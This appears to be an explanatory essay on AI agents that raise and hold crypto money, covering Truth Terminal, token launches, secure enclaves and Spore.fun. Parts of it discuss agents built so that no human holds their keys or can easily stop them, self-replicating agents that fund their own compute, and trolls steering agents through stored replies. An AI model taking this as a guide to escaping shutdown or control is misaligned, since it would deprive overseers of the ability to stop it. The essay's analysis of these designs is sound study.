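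These accounts are compatible if "writes" means only that the words came from the model. But a person who chooses among drafts can strongly influence what gets posted. Suppose one draft in twenty mentions a certain token. Someone who looks at ten drafts has about a 40% chance of finding at least one that does, and can then decide whether to post it. Ayrey had this power, though none of the published evidence suggests that he used it to promote GOAT. The bot's most lucrative post was the reply that gave out its Solana address, and if Lazar is right about how replies worked, Ayrey must have let it through. Arkham, though enthusiastic about the whole affair, also noted that the bot relied on human intermediaries to create the wallet.

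Nobody gave Truth Terminal the goal of making money. Ayrey wanted a stand-in for himself, and his coding error produced something else. If the bot pursued anything, it was the spread of its jokes. However, it was already generating ideas about a token in July 2024, and Lazar reports that in August Ayrey himself "signaled an intention to do something like this". That makes it harder to believe that GOAT was entirely unexpected, but it isn't evidence that Ayrey launched it.

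Ayrey could also stop or change the bot. When the pressure from token promoters became too much, he added a filter that reduced the bot's dealings with crypto. X could have suspended the account. No model company had similar power over a copy of Llama, which made Ayrey more independent but not the bot.

The running costs are less well documented. In its July posts, the bot asked for money for hardware and tuning, and Andreessen's grant would have covered much of both. But Ayrey ran the wallets, so he or someone acting for him must have paid any bills from them.

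Ayrey treated the tokens in the bot's wallet as belonging to the bot, but he also had his own. On 21 October he disclosed that he held 1.25 million GOAT, about two-thirds as many as the bot, and four days later Lazar valued his holding at over $800,000. According to IQ.wiki, he said that these tokens were gifts and that he hadn't traded them. Boing Boing had reported five days earlier that he mentioned buying some GOAT himself. Both could be true if the purchase was small or separate, but the record doesn't show whether it was. He promised not to change his holdings until a transparent governance system was in place, and not to trade on what he knew about the project's internal workings.

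The promise mattered because he had inside knowledge, as a company's executives do before an announcement. He could see what the bot was about to post, choose which draft went out, and hold the token it might mention.

### The foundation

From October 2024, Ayrey planned to move the bot's wallets into a legal entity such as a trust. He said publicly that this was to protect the bot. Another reason was tax. Vasileva reports that lawyers were trying to assign the tokens to Truth Terminal without leaving him with a huge tax bill on unrealized gains.

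Ayrey announced a foundation in January 2025. According to ChainCatcher's *Truth Terminal established a foundation and completed off-exchange trading of FARTCOIN* (2025), it would manage the wallets and intellectual property, protect the project from outside interference, and provide legal and development help. Ayrey said it had enough money to hire a team, give grants and buy equipment such as GPUs, the processors that run AI models. He and a finance committee discussed the Fartcoin sale at the start of the month and then accepted the private offer. Part of the proceeds went into more GOAT, and Vasileva put the bot's share of that token at about 0.5% of the supply, up from about 0.2% in October.

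The foundation can sign contracts through human custodians, which Dodge describes as a step towards legal personhood for the bot. The arrangement is also fairly ordinary, since people often put money in trust for someone who can't manage it, such as a child. Here the beneficiary is a program, and the trustees have to decide what counts as its wishes by reading its text. Ayrey has helped to select that text, and in 2025 the bot repeatedly offered to give him all its memecoin money.

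Ayrey called the structure a short-term solution on the way to making Truth Terminal an autonomous entity. He told Dodge he hoped that once it had grown out of its "teenagehood" it would become an investor and sit on the board of his research lab, Upward Spiral, where people were talking to it to train it towards friendlier behaviour. He also wanted to treat it with dignity because future models will learn from stories on the internet, and he wanted those stories to include one about a person treating an AI well.

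There is little public evidence that Truth Terminal had become autonomous by 2026. *Paper Agents, Paper Gains*, a May 2026 survey of AI agents that invest in crypto, found that the vast majority did not trade autonomously. It listed Truth Terminal among the projects that describe their trades in dashboards or posts without giving the addresses where outsiders could check them. Arkham had identified the bot's original wallet in 2024, so anyone could see donations arrive, but by January 2025 some of the holdings had moved to a new address.

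### Mistaken versions of the story

Truth Terminal did not launch GOAT, although several accounts overstate its role. *Paper Agents, Paper Gains*, for example, lists it among projects that raised capital through public token launches. Horowitz and Andreessen attribute the token to an anonymous developer, Lazar says an unidentified person created it, and Ayrey told the Collective Intelligence Project that people felt an urge to make memecoins around the bot's ideas. A project that launches a token can keep part of the supply and sell it to cover its costs, but Truth Terminal had no such allocation and received only what others chose to send.

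The same survey calls Andreessen's payment a private investment. He sent it as a grant, and there was no company to buy shares in. Marino and Juels write that the bot "was given a crypto wallet containing a meme token", and that it increased the token's value through promotion. This is closer to the truth, but it implies that a single benefactor handed over a full wallet, when the tokens came from many strangers who each had holdings to promote.

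Truth Terminal couldn't move any tokens, so The Donut is wrong that Ayrey set it up to operate autonomously on "certain crypto blockchain systems". The Donut also exaggerates in saying that he set it up to operate autonomously on X. The newsletter brainwormsusa summarized the story better, saying that the bot made its fortune from crypto donations after its posts gave rise to some popular memes.

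### A performance, or a persuasive machine?

Some people took the story as a warning. According to the Daily Dot, it spread largely because of a post in which the account AISafetyMemes said that Andreessen had sent the bitcoin to an AI agent "to help it escape into the wild". On this reading, a model formed an obsession, spread it "like a memetic supervirus" and grew rich. The terms that Andreessen accepted do not mention escape, and the closest item is a request for a processor.

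Others thought Ayrey controlled Truth Terminal. The blog amistrongeryet described him as a performance artist with a program that posts mostly word salad. Considerable evidence supports this view. Ayrey chose which drafts to post, wrote about the Goatse religion in his own name months before GOAT existed, and held a large amount of the token. Lazar, who admired the project, placed it somewhere between performance art, eccentric research on AI behaviour and a pump-and-dump, in which insiders talk up an asset and then sell it.

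But the performance can't explain everything. Andreessen, the people who sent tokens and the developer of GOAT acted for their own reasons, and Ayrey didn't control them or the automated accounts. He described himself as "not a crypto person at all", and Blockworks reported that he was surprised when traders took up his experiment. He told the Collective Intelligence Project that the model was funny and memorable enough to persuade him to act on its behalf. He has an obvious interest in telling the story that way, but people often do things for entertaining characters, including fictional ones.

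GOAT's price plummeted when somebody noticed a spelling mistake in one of the bot's posts and concluded that a human must have written it. This was a bad inference, because language models also make spelling mistakes, and the price recovered. But the drop suggests that much of the token's value depended on buyers believing that a machine wrote the posts. If so, a skilled ghostwriter could have produced the same boom for as long as nobody found out.

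The evidence best fits an account in which the model supplied the words, Ayrey selected them, and strangers did the financial work for profit. Nobody seems to have planned to raise anything like the sums involved, even if Ayrey had toyed with the idea of a coin. This is less alarming than an AI raising money on its own, but it is still concerning. Truth Terminal held no wallet keys, yet it ended up with millions of dollars set aside in its name because people who did hold keys could profit from it.

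Lazar calls the episode a kind of inoculation, a small shock that might help institutions prepare for stranger ones. It would serve that purpose better if outsiders could tell how much a person had steered it. A complete log of Truth Terminal's drafts, with Ayrey's choices marked, would answer most of that question. Partly in response to this case, other developers tried to avoid the question by building TEE_HEE, an agent whose passwords and keys no human was supposed to hold.

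## How agents raise money through tokens

TEE_HEE was unusual because most developers who hoped to repeat Truth Terminal's success copied how it made money but left people in charge of the keys. These new projects launched their own tokens, whereas strangers had launched GOAT and decided how much of it to give Truth Terminal.

A token's creator can buy or set aside part of the supply early and sell it later. The site that hosts the launch may also pay the creator a cut of every trade. Other people can donate tokens to an agent, as they did to Truth Terminal. Some platforms make customers pay for an agent's work in a particular token, but this is income from selling a service.

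### A launch on a bonding curve

Nobody owns a new token yet, so buyers have nobody to buy it from. Launch sites get round this with a smart contract that sells the tokens to anyone, and buys them back from anyone, at a price that a formula fixes. This schedule of prices is a bonding curve. The usual formula is

x · y = k

Here x is the amount of currency in the contract, y is the number of tokens left in it, and k never changes. A buyer puts in currency and takes out enough tokens to keep the product x × y the same. The price of the next small purchase is x / y.

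Suppose a contract starts with 1,000 tokens and 19 coins, so k is 19,000. Nobody has deposited the 19 coins. They exist only in the formula, where they stop the first price from being zero. Leaving fees aside, the launch might go like this:

| Step | Tokens in contract | Coins in contract | Payment | Price of next token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1,000 | 19 | | 0.019 |
| First buyer takes 50 tokens | 950 | 20 | Pays 1 | 0.021 |
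| Others take 700 tokens | 250 | 76 | Pay 56 | 0.304 |
| Late buyer takes 50 tokens | 200 | 95 | Pays 19 | 0.475 |
| First buyer sells 50 tokens | 250 | 76 | Receives 19 | 0.304 |
| Late buyer sells 50 tokens | 300 | 63.33 | Receives 12.67 | 0.211 |

The first buyer and the late buyer each took 5% of the supply, but the late buyer paid 19 times as much. *Resisting Manipulative Bots in Meme Coin Copy Trading* (2026) derives that the price is proportional to the square of the number of coins in the contract. Here the number of coins had grown fivefold by the peak, so the price had grown 25-fold.

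At the peak the market capitalisation is 475 coins (1,000 tokens at 0.475), but the buyers have put in only 76 real coins. The contract can't pay out more than that, so if they all sold, they would together receive 16% of the market capitalisation.

The first buyer's 5% appears to be worth 23.75 coins but sells for 19, because each token sold lowers the price of the next. The first buyer still makes a profit of 18 coins on an outlay of 1, all of it from the other buyers. The late buyer, who sells second, loses a third of the money they put in. In *Early-Buyer Groups and Fast-Wallet Teams on a Bonding-Curve Launchpad*, Gafarov (2026) describes early profit on pump.fun, the site where GOAT began, as a transfer from later buyers to earlier ones.

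Pump.fun uses the same formula with larger numbers, which *Predicting the success of new crypto-tokens* (Marino, Naviglio and colleagues, 2026) gives. Each launch creates a billion tokens, and the curve starts with 30 imaginary SOL (the currency of the Solana blockchain). Once buyers have put in about 85 real SOL, the token "graduates", and the site moves the SOL and the 206.9 million unsold tokens to an ordinary exchange pool. The token's market capitalisation is then about 411 SOL, but the pool holds only about 85. Someone who sold 5% of the supply straight away would get about 16.5 SOL, although the quoted price implies 20.5.

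Of the 655,770 tokens that people launched on pump.fun in September 2025, only 4,338 graduated. Gafarov recorded 200,443 launches over 88 hours in late September 2026. Among those with complete records, about 3% graduated and 53% never held more than 1 SOL. Programs are often the first buyers. One team of 126 wallets bought into about 5% of all launches, typically making its first purchase two seconds after the token appeared. An agent that launches a token can therefore expect to sell the cheapest part of the supply to other programs.

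### What the creator gets

In 2025, Pump.fun charged 1.25% of the value of each trade along the curve, including 0.3% that went to the token's creator. If buyers take a token to graduation and nobody sells before then, the creator earns about a quarter of a SOL, or $50 at $200 per SOL. That could run an agent that costs $1 an hour for two days. To cover its costs from the 0.3% fee, the agent would need people to trade $8,000 worth of its token every day.

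An early stake in an agent's token can look worth more than its creator paid for it. Pear by Virtuals, a guide to the launch platform Virtuals Protocol, gives the example of a creator who spends 2,000 VIRTUAL, the platform's own token, worth about $3,000 at the time. This buys 24.8% of the new agent token's supply and sets its market capitalisation at 10,600 VIRTUAL. The stake then looks worth about 2,630 VIRTUAL, over 30% more than the creator paid, before anyone else has bought. If the creator sold it back immediately, the platform's pricing formula would return slightly less than 2,000 VIRTUAL.

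A creator can turn its stake into money only if other people buy the token, and selling the stake lowers the price that attracted them. Marino and colleagues found that pump.fun creators systematically sold out before graduation. A creator who does this gives up the later trading fees, so an agent seeking a steady income would have a reason to keep its stake, though its operator may prefer immediate cash.

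### ElizaOS and the ai16z fund

ai16z, a punning reference to Andreessen's firm a16z, was the first big project to use a token to raise money for an AI agent. The programmer Shaw Walters launched it in October 2024 on Daos.fun, a site where people raise money for an investment fund by selling tokens in it. His agent imitated Andreessen and was supposed to run the fund on tips from the token's holders. It would track how much money it would have made by following each person's advice, and would trust people accordingly.

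After Andreessen posted about the fund, its market capitalisation briefly reached $96.6 million, according to The Block's *Marc Andreessen shoutouts help AI-powered VC fund ai16z to nearly $100 million* (2024). The fund held about $1 million, mostly in another of Walters's own tokens. Even a sceptical report, Protos' *Marc Andreessen’s crypto-trading AI breakthrough is human-operated*, wrongly described the subsequent fall in the token's price as a loss of two-thirds of the fund's assets.

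Protos was right that humans controlled the fund. Walters ran it, and a human held the private keys. The project's FAQ said that the agent would trade by itself "in the near future". Hu and colleagues nevertheless cite ai16z as a fund that an agent fully manages, which is how the project advertised itself but not how it worked at launch. A year later, *Paper Agents, Paper Gains* counted it among only three of ten prominent projects that actively traded pooled money, but could not establish whether software or a person signed the trades. On 30 November 2025 the fund managed $138,957 for 101,025 token holders, or about $1.40 each.

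The software behind the agent spread further than the fund. Walters and his collaborators published it as an open-source framework, which they later renamed ElizaOS. Their paper about it, *Eliza* (2025), promises developers an effortless way to launch an agent that uses blockchains. The framework supplies the usual agent loop. Trading is one of more than 90 optional add-ons, so many ElizaOS agents can't trade at all. *Paper Agents, Paper Gains* reports that the framework's own developers said language models "cannot trade well" without human insight. The framework does make it easy to issue tokens. Marino and Juels mention a ready-made "Token Launcher" agent that creates memecoins, manages the pool of money behind them and runs viral campaigns.

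The fund's token peaked at about $2.47 on 2 January 2025, with a market capitalisation above $2.6 billion, and had lost 92% of its value by March. Claim Depot's *They Named It After a Top VC Firm* summarises the source of these figures, a class action that a buyer filed in New York in April 2026. The complaint alleged that the founders had sold a human-controlled agent as autonomous, and that insiders had taken 40% of the supply when the project replaced its old token with a new one in late 2025. It identified at least 3,945 wallets with losses. A core developer called the suit meritless and said the team could show it had built everything it promised, according to ElizaOS (2026), the project's community newsletter.

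The two sides settled, so no court decided who was right. In August 2026 Walters called the claim "ridiculous" but said the team couldn't afford to fight it and had handed over its remaining treasury. The Block's *Eliza Labs founder declares native token 'dead,' winds down foundation* (2026) quotes his post: "The token is dead. Completely." The Defiant's *Eliza Labs' Shaw Walters Says ai16z Token Is 'Dead'* put the token's remaining value at about $305,000.

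As the settlement suggests, a project that raises money by selling tokens takes on thousands of buyers who may demand their money back. The break-even condition leaves out this cost.

### Virtuals Protocol, Luna and aixbt

Virtuals Protocol, which began selling agent tokens on bonding curves in October 2024, turned the ai16z approach into a standard product. A creator pays 100 VIRTUAL and gets an agent with its own token. When buyers have put in about 42,000 VIRTUAL, the token moves to an ordinary exchange pool. TokenRadar's *Virtuals Protocol (VIRTUAL)* reports that the platform then locks the pool for ten years, which prevents the creator from withdrawing the money in it.

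Virtuals charges a 1% fee on trades. TokenRadar reports that the platform keeps the whole fee until the token moves to the exchange, after which the creator gets 70%. Forkast reports that the creator gets 70% from the start. In both accounts, the creator eventually receives 0.7% of trading volume, so an agent that costs $24 a day to run would need about $3,400 of daily trading. According to Forkast, customers also pay in VIRTUAL each time they use an agent, and this money goes to the agent's own wallet.

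People buy agent tokens with VIRTUAL, so demand for any of the agents supports the platform's token. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) looked at 13 agent projects with listed tokens and found that Virtuals accounted for $409 million, about 90% of their combined market capitalisation. Most tokens for particular applications were worth less than $1 million each. *Where AI meets blockchain* (Wu, 2026) gives a higher value for VIRTUAL, $500 million to $800 million.

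Luna, an early agent on the Virtuals platform, is a virtual singer with more than a million TikTok followers. Its developers launched its token there and describe the wallet as Luna's own. The agent is said to have chosen the winners of a mural competition and paid them from that wallet. If so, it made a real but small spending decision. The ledger can be used to confirm the payments, but not who chose the winners. The money went on publicity, and somebody still had to pay for the model and the server.

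The second well-known agent, aixbt, posts commentary on crypto markets. Its makers also launched its token through Virtuals, and people who hold enough of it can use a more detailed analysis tool. But when someone buys the token from another holder to get access, the seller gets the price and the makers get only a share of the trading fee.

*Paper Agents, Paper Gains* classed aixbt as an adviser because it suggests trades but does not make them. The survey found 421,080 holders of aixbt's token and $3,393 in the agent's public wallet, which is less than a cent per holder. An attacker had earlier taken about $100,000 worth of ether from the wallet. The developers may also keep income elsewhere, so the balance does not measure what the project earned, but it does show that an agent can hold little money even when its token is popular.

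### From the peak to late 2026

Estimates of the sector's value depend on what the researchers count. Hu and colleagues cite $10 billion for AI agents on decentralised systems in December 2024. *Paper Agents, Paper Gains* reports a peak in January 2025, then falls of 88–99% by mid-year. The most careful later figures, from Shen, Zhang and colleagues' updated survey *Web3 × AI Agents* (2025), cover a much wider group that includes sellers of computing power and data.

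| Date | What the figure covers | Market capitalisation | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | AI agents on decentralised systems | $10 billion | Hu and colleagues |
| 6 April 2025 | 275 AI and agent tokens | $18.05 billion | Shen and colleagues |
| May 2026 | 13 listed agent projects | About $450 million | *Toward Web 4.0* |
| 1 September 2026 | The same 275 tokens as in April 2025 | $11.48 billion | Shen and colleagues |
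| 1 September 2026 | All 979 tokens in the updated survey | $16.03 billion | Shen and colleagues |

The 36% fall in the group of 275 understates how far agent tokens fell, because the comparison starts in April 2025, three months after the peak, and infrastructure projects make up about three-quarters of the value in the updated survey. Shen and colleagues found that 80 of the 275 tokens had stopped trading by September 2026, but these accounted for almost none of the loss. Prices were still falling in the autumn, and *Crypto Bubble Check* (Francis, 2026) reported on 9 November that AI tokens had lost 29.7% in 30 days, about three times as much as Bitcoin.

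Buyers bore most of the losses. *Paper Agents, Paper Gains* traced 925,323 token holders across 11 agent projects on Solana and found that they had lost $191.7 million between them, or about $207 each on average, while the projects' treasuries showed more than $30 million in paper gains. The top 1% of wallets made $1.81 billion, or 81.4% of all the gains, but the typical buyer lost money on every platform. The tokens had fallen 93% on average from their highs. Two of the survey's three authors work for Pantera Capital, a crypto investment firm with little reason to make the sector look bad.

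Gafarov found a similar pattern among ordinary memecoins. In launches where coordinated groups of wallets had bought early, the groups made an average of about 0.2 SOL per token, and late buyers together lost about 2.3 SOL. Most of those losses went to other early buyers, the creators and fees. Gafarov also simulated a trader who copied the groups as soon as they became visible, and the trader lost money under all 32 sets of assumptions. Agents that tried to fund themselves by trading such tokens would face the same market.

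### Whether tokens can pay an agent's bills

Tokens have clearly raised money for people who build agents, but it is less clear that they give an agent an income. Buyers mostly paid because they expected the price to rise, and the price rose and fell with public attention. The price of ai16z jumped because a famous investor joked about it, before its agent had made a single trade. This money tends to arrive all at once. A creator can sell a stake only once, and trading fees stop when traders move on to another token.

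An agent could try launching one token after another, since each costs at most a few dollars. Marino and colleagues found addresses that issued more than 2,000 tokens in a month. But even the most successful creator in their ranking got only 9 of 107 tokens to graduate, and each launch needs new buyers.

Defenders of tokens can reply that the buyers' motives don't matter. A server company charges the same price whether the money came from a satisfied customer or a gambler, and running an agent is cheap compared with the sums traded in a boom. Suppose traders exchange $1 million of an agent's token on its best day. At Virtuals' rate of 0.7%, the creator earns $7,000, enough to run a $1-an-hour agent for 290 days. If trading then falls by 99%, the fees still come to $70 a day, more than the $24 a day the agent costs to run. The fees stop covering that cost only when trading has fallen by about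 99.7%, and the agent then has to draw on its savings.

This reply seems right, because trading fees recur for as long as trading does and so count as income in the break-even condition. But the example starts with a token far more popular than most. Most pump.fun tokens never collect more than 1 SOL, and most of the application tokens in *Toward Web 4.0* each had a total value below $1 million. Tokens look like a workable source of income for a few famous agents, perhaps for a year or two, and a poor one for the rest.

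Selling services would be steadier than raising money through tokens, and some agents on Virtuals do it. According to Coin Bureau (2026), the platform says its agents had completed about 2.28 million jobs and earned $4.08 million in total by 7 October 2026, or about $1.79 a job. In February 2026 Virtuals was also advertising $478 million of "agentic GDP", its own measure, which includes transactions the agents initiate. Sawinyh (2026), in *The AI Agent Economy Onchain*, warns that much of the reported activity takes place inside closed ecosystems and may amount to tokens circulating within them. The $4.08 million is therefore the more useful figure, though it is unaudited and may include agents paying one another.

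An agent can fund itself only if the money reaches a wallet it can spend from. By default, a token's trading fees go to whoever created it, usually a person or a company, but the creator's address can be the agent's own. Sawinyh reports that somebody launched a token on Base for an agent called clawd.atg.eth, that the trading fees went directly to the agent's wallet, and that the agent then deployed a smart contract to lock up the proceeds. Sawinyh doesn't say how much the agent received or whether its operator kept a copy of the wallet's key.

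## Agents whose keys no human holds

An operator can't prove that they have deleted their copy of an agent's key, because they may have written it down elsewhere and the ledger doesn't show who used it. TEE_HEE's developers called this the "mechanical turk problem", after the eighteenth-century chess machine with a man hidden inside. When Nous Research, the AI company that helped to build TEE_HEE, introduced the agent in October 2024, it gave the example of Truth Terminal, whose followers had to trust Ayrey to pass on the bot's words faithfully. The developers therefore had a program create TEE_HEE's key inside a secure enclave, so that no person ever saw it.

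### Sealing a program off from its host

Companies that rent out computers usually divide each one into virtual machines, which act as separate computers for different customers. The software that manages them, the hypervisor, can normally read everything in a customer's memory, including private keys. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) describes how AMD's server processors remove this access. Intel's and Arm's enclaves work in much the same way.

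When the hypervisor starts a sealed machine, a small security processor on the same chip generates an encryption key for that machine and never releases it. The chip encrypts whatever the machine writes to memory and decrypts it when the machine reads it back, so the hypervisor can read only encrypted data. If the hypervisor alters that data or replaces it with an old copy, the hardware raises an error.

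The security processor also records what software goes into the sealed machine. The software arrives in small blocks of memory, or pages, and for each page the processor computes

new digest = H(old digest, fingerprint of the page, its address, its type, its permissions)

where H is a hash function, which turns any input into a short fingerprint. Every digest depends on the one before, so changing a single byte, or loading the same pages in a different order, gives a different final digest. This final value, the measurement, identifies the software the machine started with.

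The agent's program then generates its private key as any wallet does, except that the key exists only in the encrypted memory.

A stranger can check all this over the internet through remote attestation. The program asks the security processor for a signed report, which contains the measurement and up to 64 bytes chosen by the program, enough for a fingerprint of its public key. The processor signs the report with a key that it derives from secrets built into that chip, and AMD publishes certificates linking such signatures to genuine AMD hardware. The stranger checks the signature, then builds the agent's published source code and confirms that it gives the same measurement. This works only if everyone who builds the code gets an identical file, and even a timestamp in the build can make the files differ.

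If the 64 bytes also match the agent's public key, the stranger knows that the report and the key belong together. Finally, the stranger reads the source code. If the code never sends the private key anywhere, only that program can sign payments with that key.

### What a valid report leaves open

The report identifies the code but doesn't show that the code is any good, so even a program with a deliberate backdoor gets a valid report. In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) ran agents built with OpenClaw, an open-source agent program, in an enclave together with a filter for harmful content. Users could ask for proof that the filter had checked a reply. The researchers tampered with the filter's code, the report or the reply 210 times, and verification detected every attempt. But one of their filters, Llama Guard 3, recognised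 only 54% of the unsafe messages in their test, so valid proof that it had checked a reply would not have shown that the reply was safe.

The measurement also covers only what the machine loads at boot, so it can't show what was loaded later or whether someone has since exploited a bug. This matters more for an AI agent than for most programs, because an agent's behaviour depends heavily on text it reads while running.

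An enclave also does not keep the machine running. Asad and colleagues write that no design can guarantee this against "an adversary who controls the power switch". If the machine shuts down and its memory held the only copy of a key, the money at that key's address is lost for good. *Dstack* (Zhou, Wang and Yin, 2025) presents a framework from the company Phala Network that lets sealed programs move between machines, which reduces this danger as long as somebody offers another machine.

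Researchers have repeatedly shown that a person with physical access to a machine can defeat current enclaves, and Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, considers it unrealistic to wait for robust hardware fixes. Guarded data centres offer some protection, but an enclave's attestation report proves only that the chip is genuine and doesn't show who manages the machine. *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (2025) similarly notes that enclaves implicitly depend on trust in the cloud provider, yet nothing in the report ties it to that provider.

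This creates a trade-off for anyone who wants an agent that no one can stop. Running it on machines with many independent owners makes it harder to shut down, but any of those owners might physically attack the hardware. A large cloud company is less likely to do that, but it can switch the agent off at once.

Enclaves also cost more than ordinary servers. The machine Jin and colleagues rented cost $0.192 an hour, or about $4.61 a day, while an ordinary server that could run OpenClaw cost $0.0104 an hour, or about $0.25 a day. The enclave costs less than the $14.40 a day for the model in the earlier example, but a self-funding agent would have to earn enough to cover both.

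Keeping a key in an enclave doesn't necessarily give the agent more control over its money. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026) describes Turnkey, a commercial service that keeps keys in enclaves and checks each signature against a policy, such as a spending cap or a list of approved recipients. The agent never handles the key, and whoever writes the policy controls the money. Finding out who controls an agent of this kind therefore requires reading the code that determines how its key can be used.

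### TEE_HEE's first week

Members of Nous Research and of Flashbots, an Ethereum research organisation, released TEE_HEE on 29 October 2024, a chatbot that posted on X every 30 minutes and could send and receive ether. The team ran it in an Intel enclave.

Sealing the Ethereum key was easy because the program generated it inside the enclave and never passed it to an outside service. The X account took much more work, because X lets people recover accounts, and anyone who could reset the password could take over the agent.

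The developers began with an email account from a provider that allows accounts with no recovery option. They gave the email address and password to the program, which opened a browser inside the enclave, checked that no recovery option existed and changed the password to one it had generated. It then logged in to X, changed that password too, linked the X account to the sealed email address, and removed any phone number, connected apps and open sessions. It requested the signed report, which included the X account's name, only after these steps, so the report was evidence that the takeover had already happened.

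Nous Research invited anyone to rebuild the published code and compare measurements, but the check was harder in practice. Phala, whose early version of dstack ran TEE_HEE, explains in its verification guide, *truth of AI Agent*, that the developers couldn't publish the agent's configuration file because it contained their passwords for outside services. Instead, they used a zero-knowledge proof, which proves a statement without revealing the data behind it, to show that the file named the right program. Phala also admitted that outsiders couldn't yet rebuild the underlying operating system exactly.

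The language model ran outside the enclave. TEE_HEE sent its requests to OpenRouter, a service that passes them to model companies, and Nous Research acknowledged that it was trusting OpenRouter to carry them out faithfully. A dishonest intermediary could have changed what the agent said without tampering with the enclave. The developers also supplied the access keys for these services, so they could presumably have silenced the agent by cancelling the keys.

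Seven days after launch, the program printed the account's credentials to a log so that the human administrator could recover the account or hand it to another AI. Nous Research describes this as a safety feature. The post doesn't mention releasing the Ethereum key. During those seven days, the developers could not change the agent, but they could "simply pull the power plug" on the one machine it ran on.

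Nous Research argues in the same post that "true property is defined by what one can independently defend". By this standard, TEE_HEE had a strong claim to its ether and a weaker one to its X account, which X could have suspended at any time. TEE_HEE didn't fund itself, and the post describes no way for it to pay for its model or server.

Thirty-four minutes after the public announcement of TEE_HEE, somebody launched a memecoin called TEE, and Phala reports that its valuation reached $45 million. Phala also says the attestation made it easy to verify that the agent and its developers had nothing to do with the token. The attestation can support only the claim about the agent, by showing that its program contained no code for launching tokens. It can't show what the developers did with their own wallets. For that, buyers had to rely on the developers' statement that the experiment had no connection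 with any token, although TEE_HEE was built to avoid the need for such promises.

### Spore.fun

Two months later Marvin Tong and his colleagues at Phala launched Spore.fun, a "Hunger Games for AI agents" in which each agent had to pay for its own computing. The main account of the project is a case study, *Spore in the Wild* (Hu and Rong, 2025).

Every agent used the ElizaOS framework and ran, along with its language model, in Phala's enclaves. When an agent started, it launched a token on pump.fun, set up its own X credentials inside the enclave and began posting to attract buyers. Each agent had a "genome", a file of settings such as how often it posted and how its instructions were phrased. The token's proceeds went into a treasury, which the agent used to rent computing.

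If its token's valuation reached $500,000, an agent could reproduce by copying its genome with random changes, creating a wallet for the child and launching the child's token. An agent that missed the target within a set time, such as 14 days, destroyed itself. Hu and Rong write that its remaining money went to a communal treasury, while Chaffer, Cotlage and Goldston (2025), in *A hybrid marketplace of ideas*, report that it went back to the parent. The project may have changed the rule, since the two studies describe different months.

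An agent's token could reach the $500,000 target with far less than $500,000 in purchases. Under pump.fun's pricing formula, and ignoring fees, buyers would have to put in roughly 210 SOL, or $42,000 at $200 per SOL. A few dozen traders could do that in an afternoon. They could also sell afterward, so an agent might qualify to reproduce and its token might be nearly worthless a week later.

Chaffer and colleagues report that people who held a parent agent's token voted on proposals that determined its children's characteristics and purpose, although the project's creed was that "AI must be created only by AI". Humans had also written the rules, the framework and the first agent. The agents' own actions were limited to posting, launching tokens and triggering reproduction when a number passed a threshold.

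Phala advertises Spore.fun as a "closed-loop economy" in which tokens pay for computing, but Phala also sold the computing. The experiment is therefore an easier test of self-funding than one with an unrelated host, because a company that wants its showcase to succeed can overlook an unpaid bill.

### What Hu and Rong found

Hu and Rong followed Spore.fun from January to April 2025. They collected 17,232 posts by the original agent, about 144 a day, including 946 original posts and 16,268 replies. They also traced token launches, prices and payments on the Solana blockchain, and interviewed two core developers for an hour each. The blockchain data can show when an agent launched a token but not why, so the study's explanations rely heavily on the developers and the agents' own posts.

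| Generation | Agents created |
|---|---|
| 2 | 2 (Adam and Eve) |
| 3 | 6 |
| 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 1 |

By the time Hu and Rong finished writing, all 13 descendants were dead and only the original agent survived. Its token was worth $1.1 million on paper, and its wallet held $114,072 on 18 May 2025.

At an illustrative $1 an hour, that wallet would last 13 years. Hu and Rong conclude that self-funding worked as designed, but they don't report what the agent's computing cost, how much it took in, or how much of the balance was in memecoins it might have struggled to sell. The figures show a comfortable reserve, but not whether the agent's income was covering its costs by May, when agent tokens had lost most of their value.

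The market probably contributed a lot to the family's early growth. One developer recalled that it was "so hot" that money poured into the tokens of Adam and Eve almost as soon as they launched. Hu and Rong think public attention affected the agents' early prospects more than anything in their code. If so, the experiment favored agents launched in December 2024.

### Snipers, trolls and a family quarrel

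The developers hadn't expected so many attacks. Agents paid for their children's launches from wallets that anyone could watch on the ledger, so trading bots known as snipers could detect a launch in advance. The bots bought the cheap early supply of the child's token on its bonding curve in the same block in which the token appeared. That left little for anyone else to buy cheaply, and the child had trouble attracting money.

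Hu and Rong write that snipers wiped out "Generation 1" in this way. They probably mean the first attempts to launch children, since the original agent was the sole survivor.

The developers' first patch made the parent spread its money over seven candidate tokens and keep the one snipers had bought least. This hurt honest buyers of the other six, who complained of a "pre-announced rug", a fraud in which a token's creators abandon it after people have bought in. A later version launched candidates one after another, dropped any whose early buying looked suspicious, and published a token's address only when the buying looked natural. All this took less than three months.

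Hu and Rong compare the contest to an evolutionary arms race between predators and prey. The comparison overstates the agents' role, because the developers wrote the patches. Hu and Rong also ask whether agents that need this much protection are really evolving "in the wild".

Trolls also influenced what the agents posted. The agents stored every mention and reply they received and drew on them when writing new posts, so an agent would start using an insult if people repeated it often enough. The enclave didn't prevent this, because the trolls only had to post on X and the agent's own program stored what they wrote in the sealed memory. The damage was embarrassment, but an agent that can be manipulated this way might also be manipulated into making a payment, which the enclave would sign.

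In the best-known episode, a developer proposed adding "community DNA" (traits that people had suggested) to the children of Adam and Eve, two agents with identical code. Adam posted that it wanted "no human-interaction features" in its line, while Eve responded favorably. Tong then wrote a memo, "Adam-left / Eve-right", that gave the two families different rules. Adam's descendants would launch on pump.fun without protection from snipers, and most would die quickly. Eve's would accept human proposals, limit how much each person could contribute, and set aside fixed shares of their treasury for trading, running costs and payments to the parent.

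Hu and Rong see emergent self-determination here, and attribute the split to two weeks of different experiences. A simpler explanation is that language models choose their words partly at random, so two identical copies can give opposite answers to the same question. If each copy had an even chance of accepting the proposal, Adam and Eve would have disagreed half the time without any experience. Someone would have had to ask each agent many times to tell the explanations apart. Tong, not the agents, also turned the two posts into two sets of rules.

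### The controls outside the enclave

The developers kept a kill switch that could end any agent. They could also change the agents' code, as the patches for snipers show. In a sealed system, the power to change the code is nearly as good as having the key, because a new version of the program could send the money wherever the developers liked. Dstack is supposed to make such changes visible to outsiders by having smart contracts govern which code may run, but whoever controls the contract still decides what that code is.

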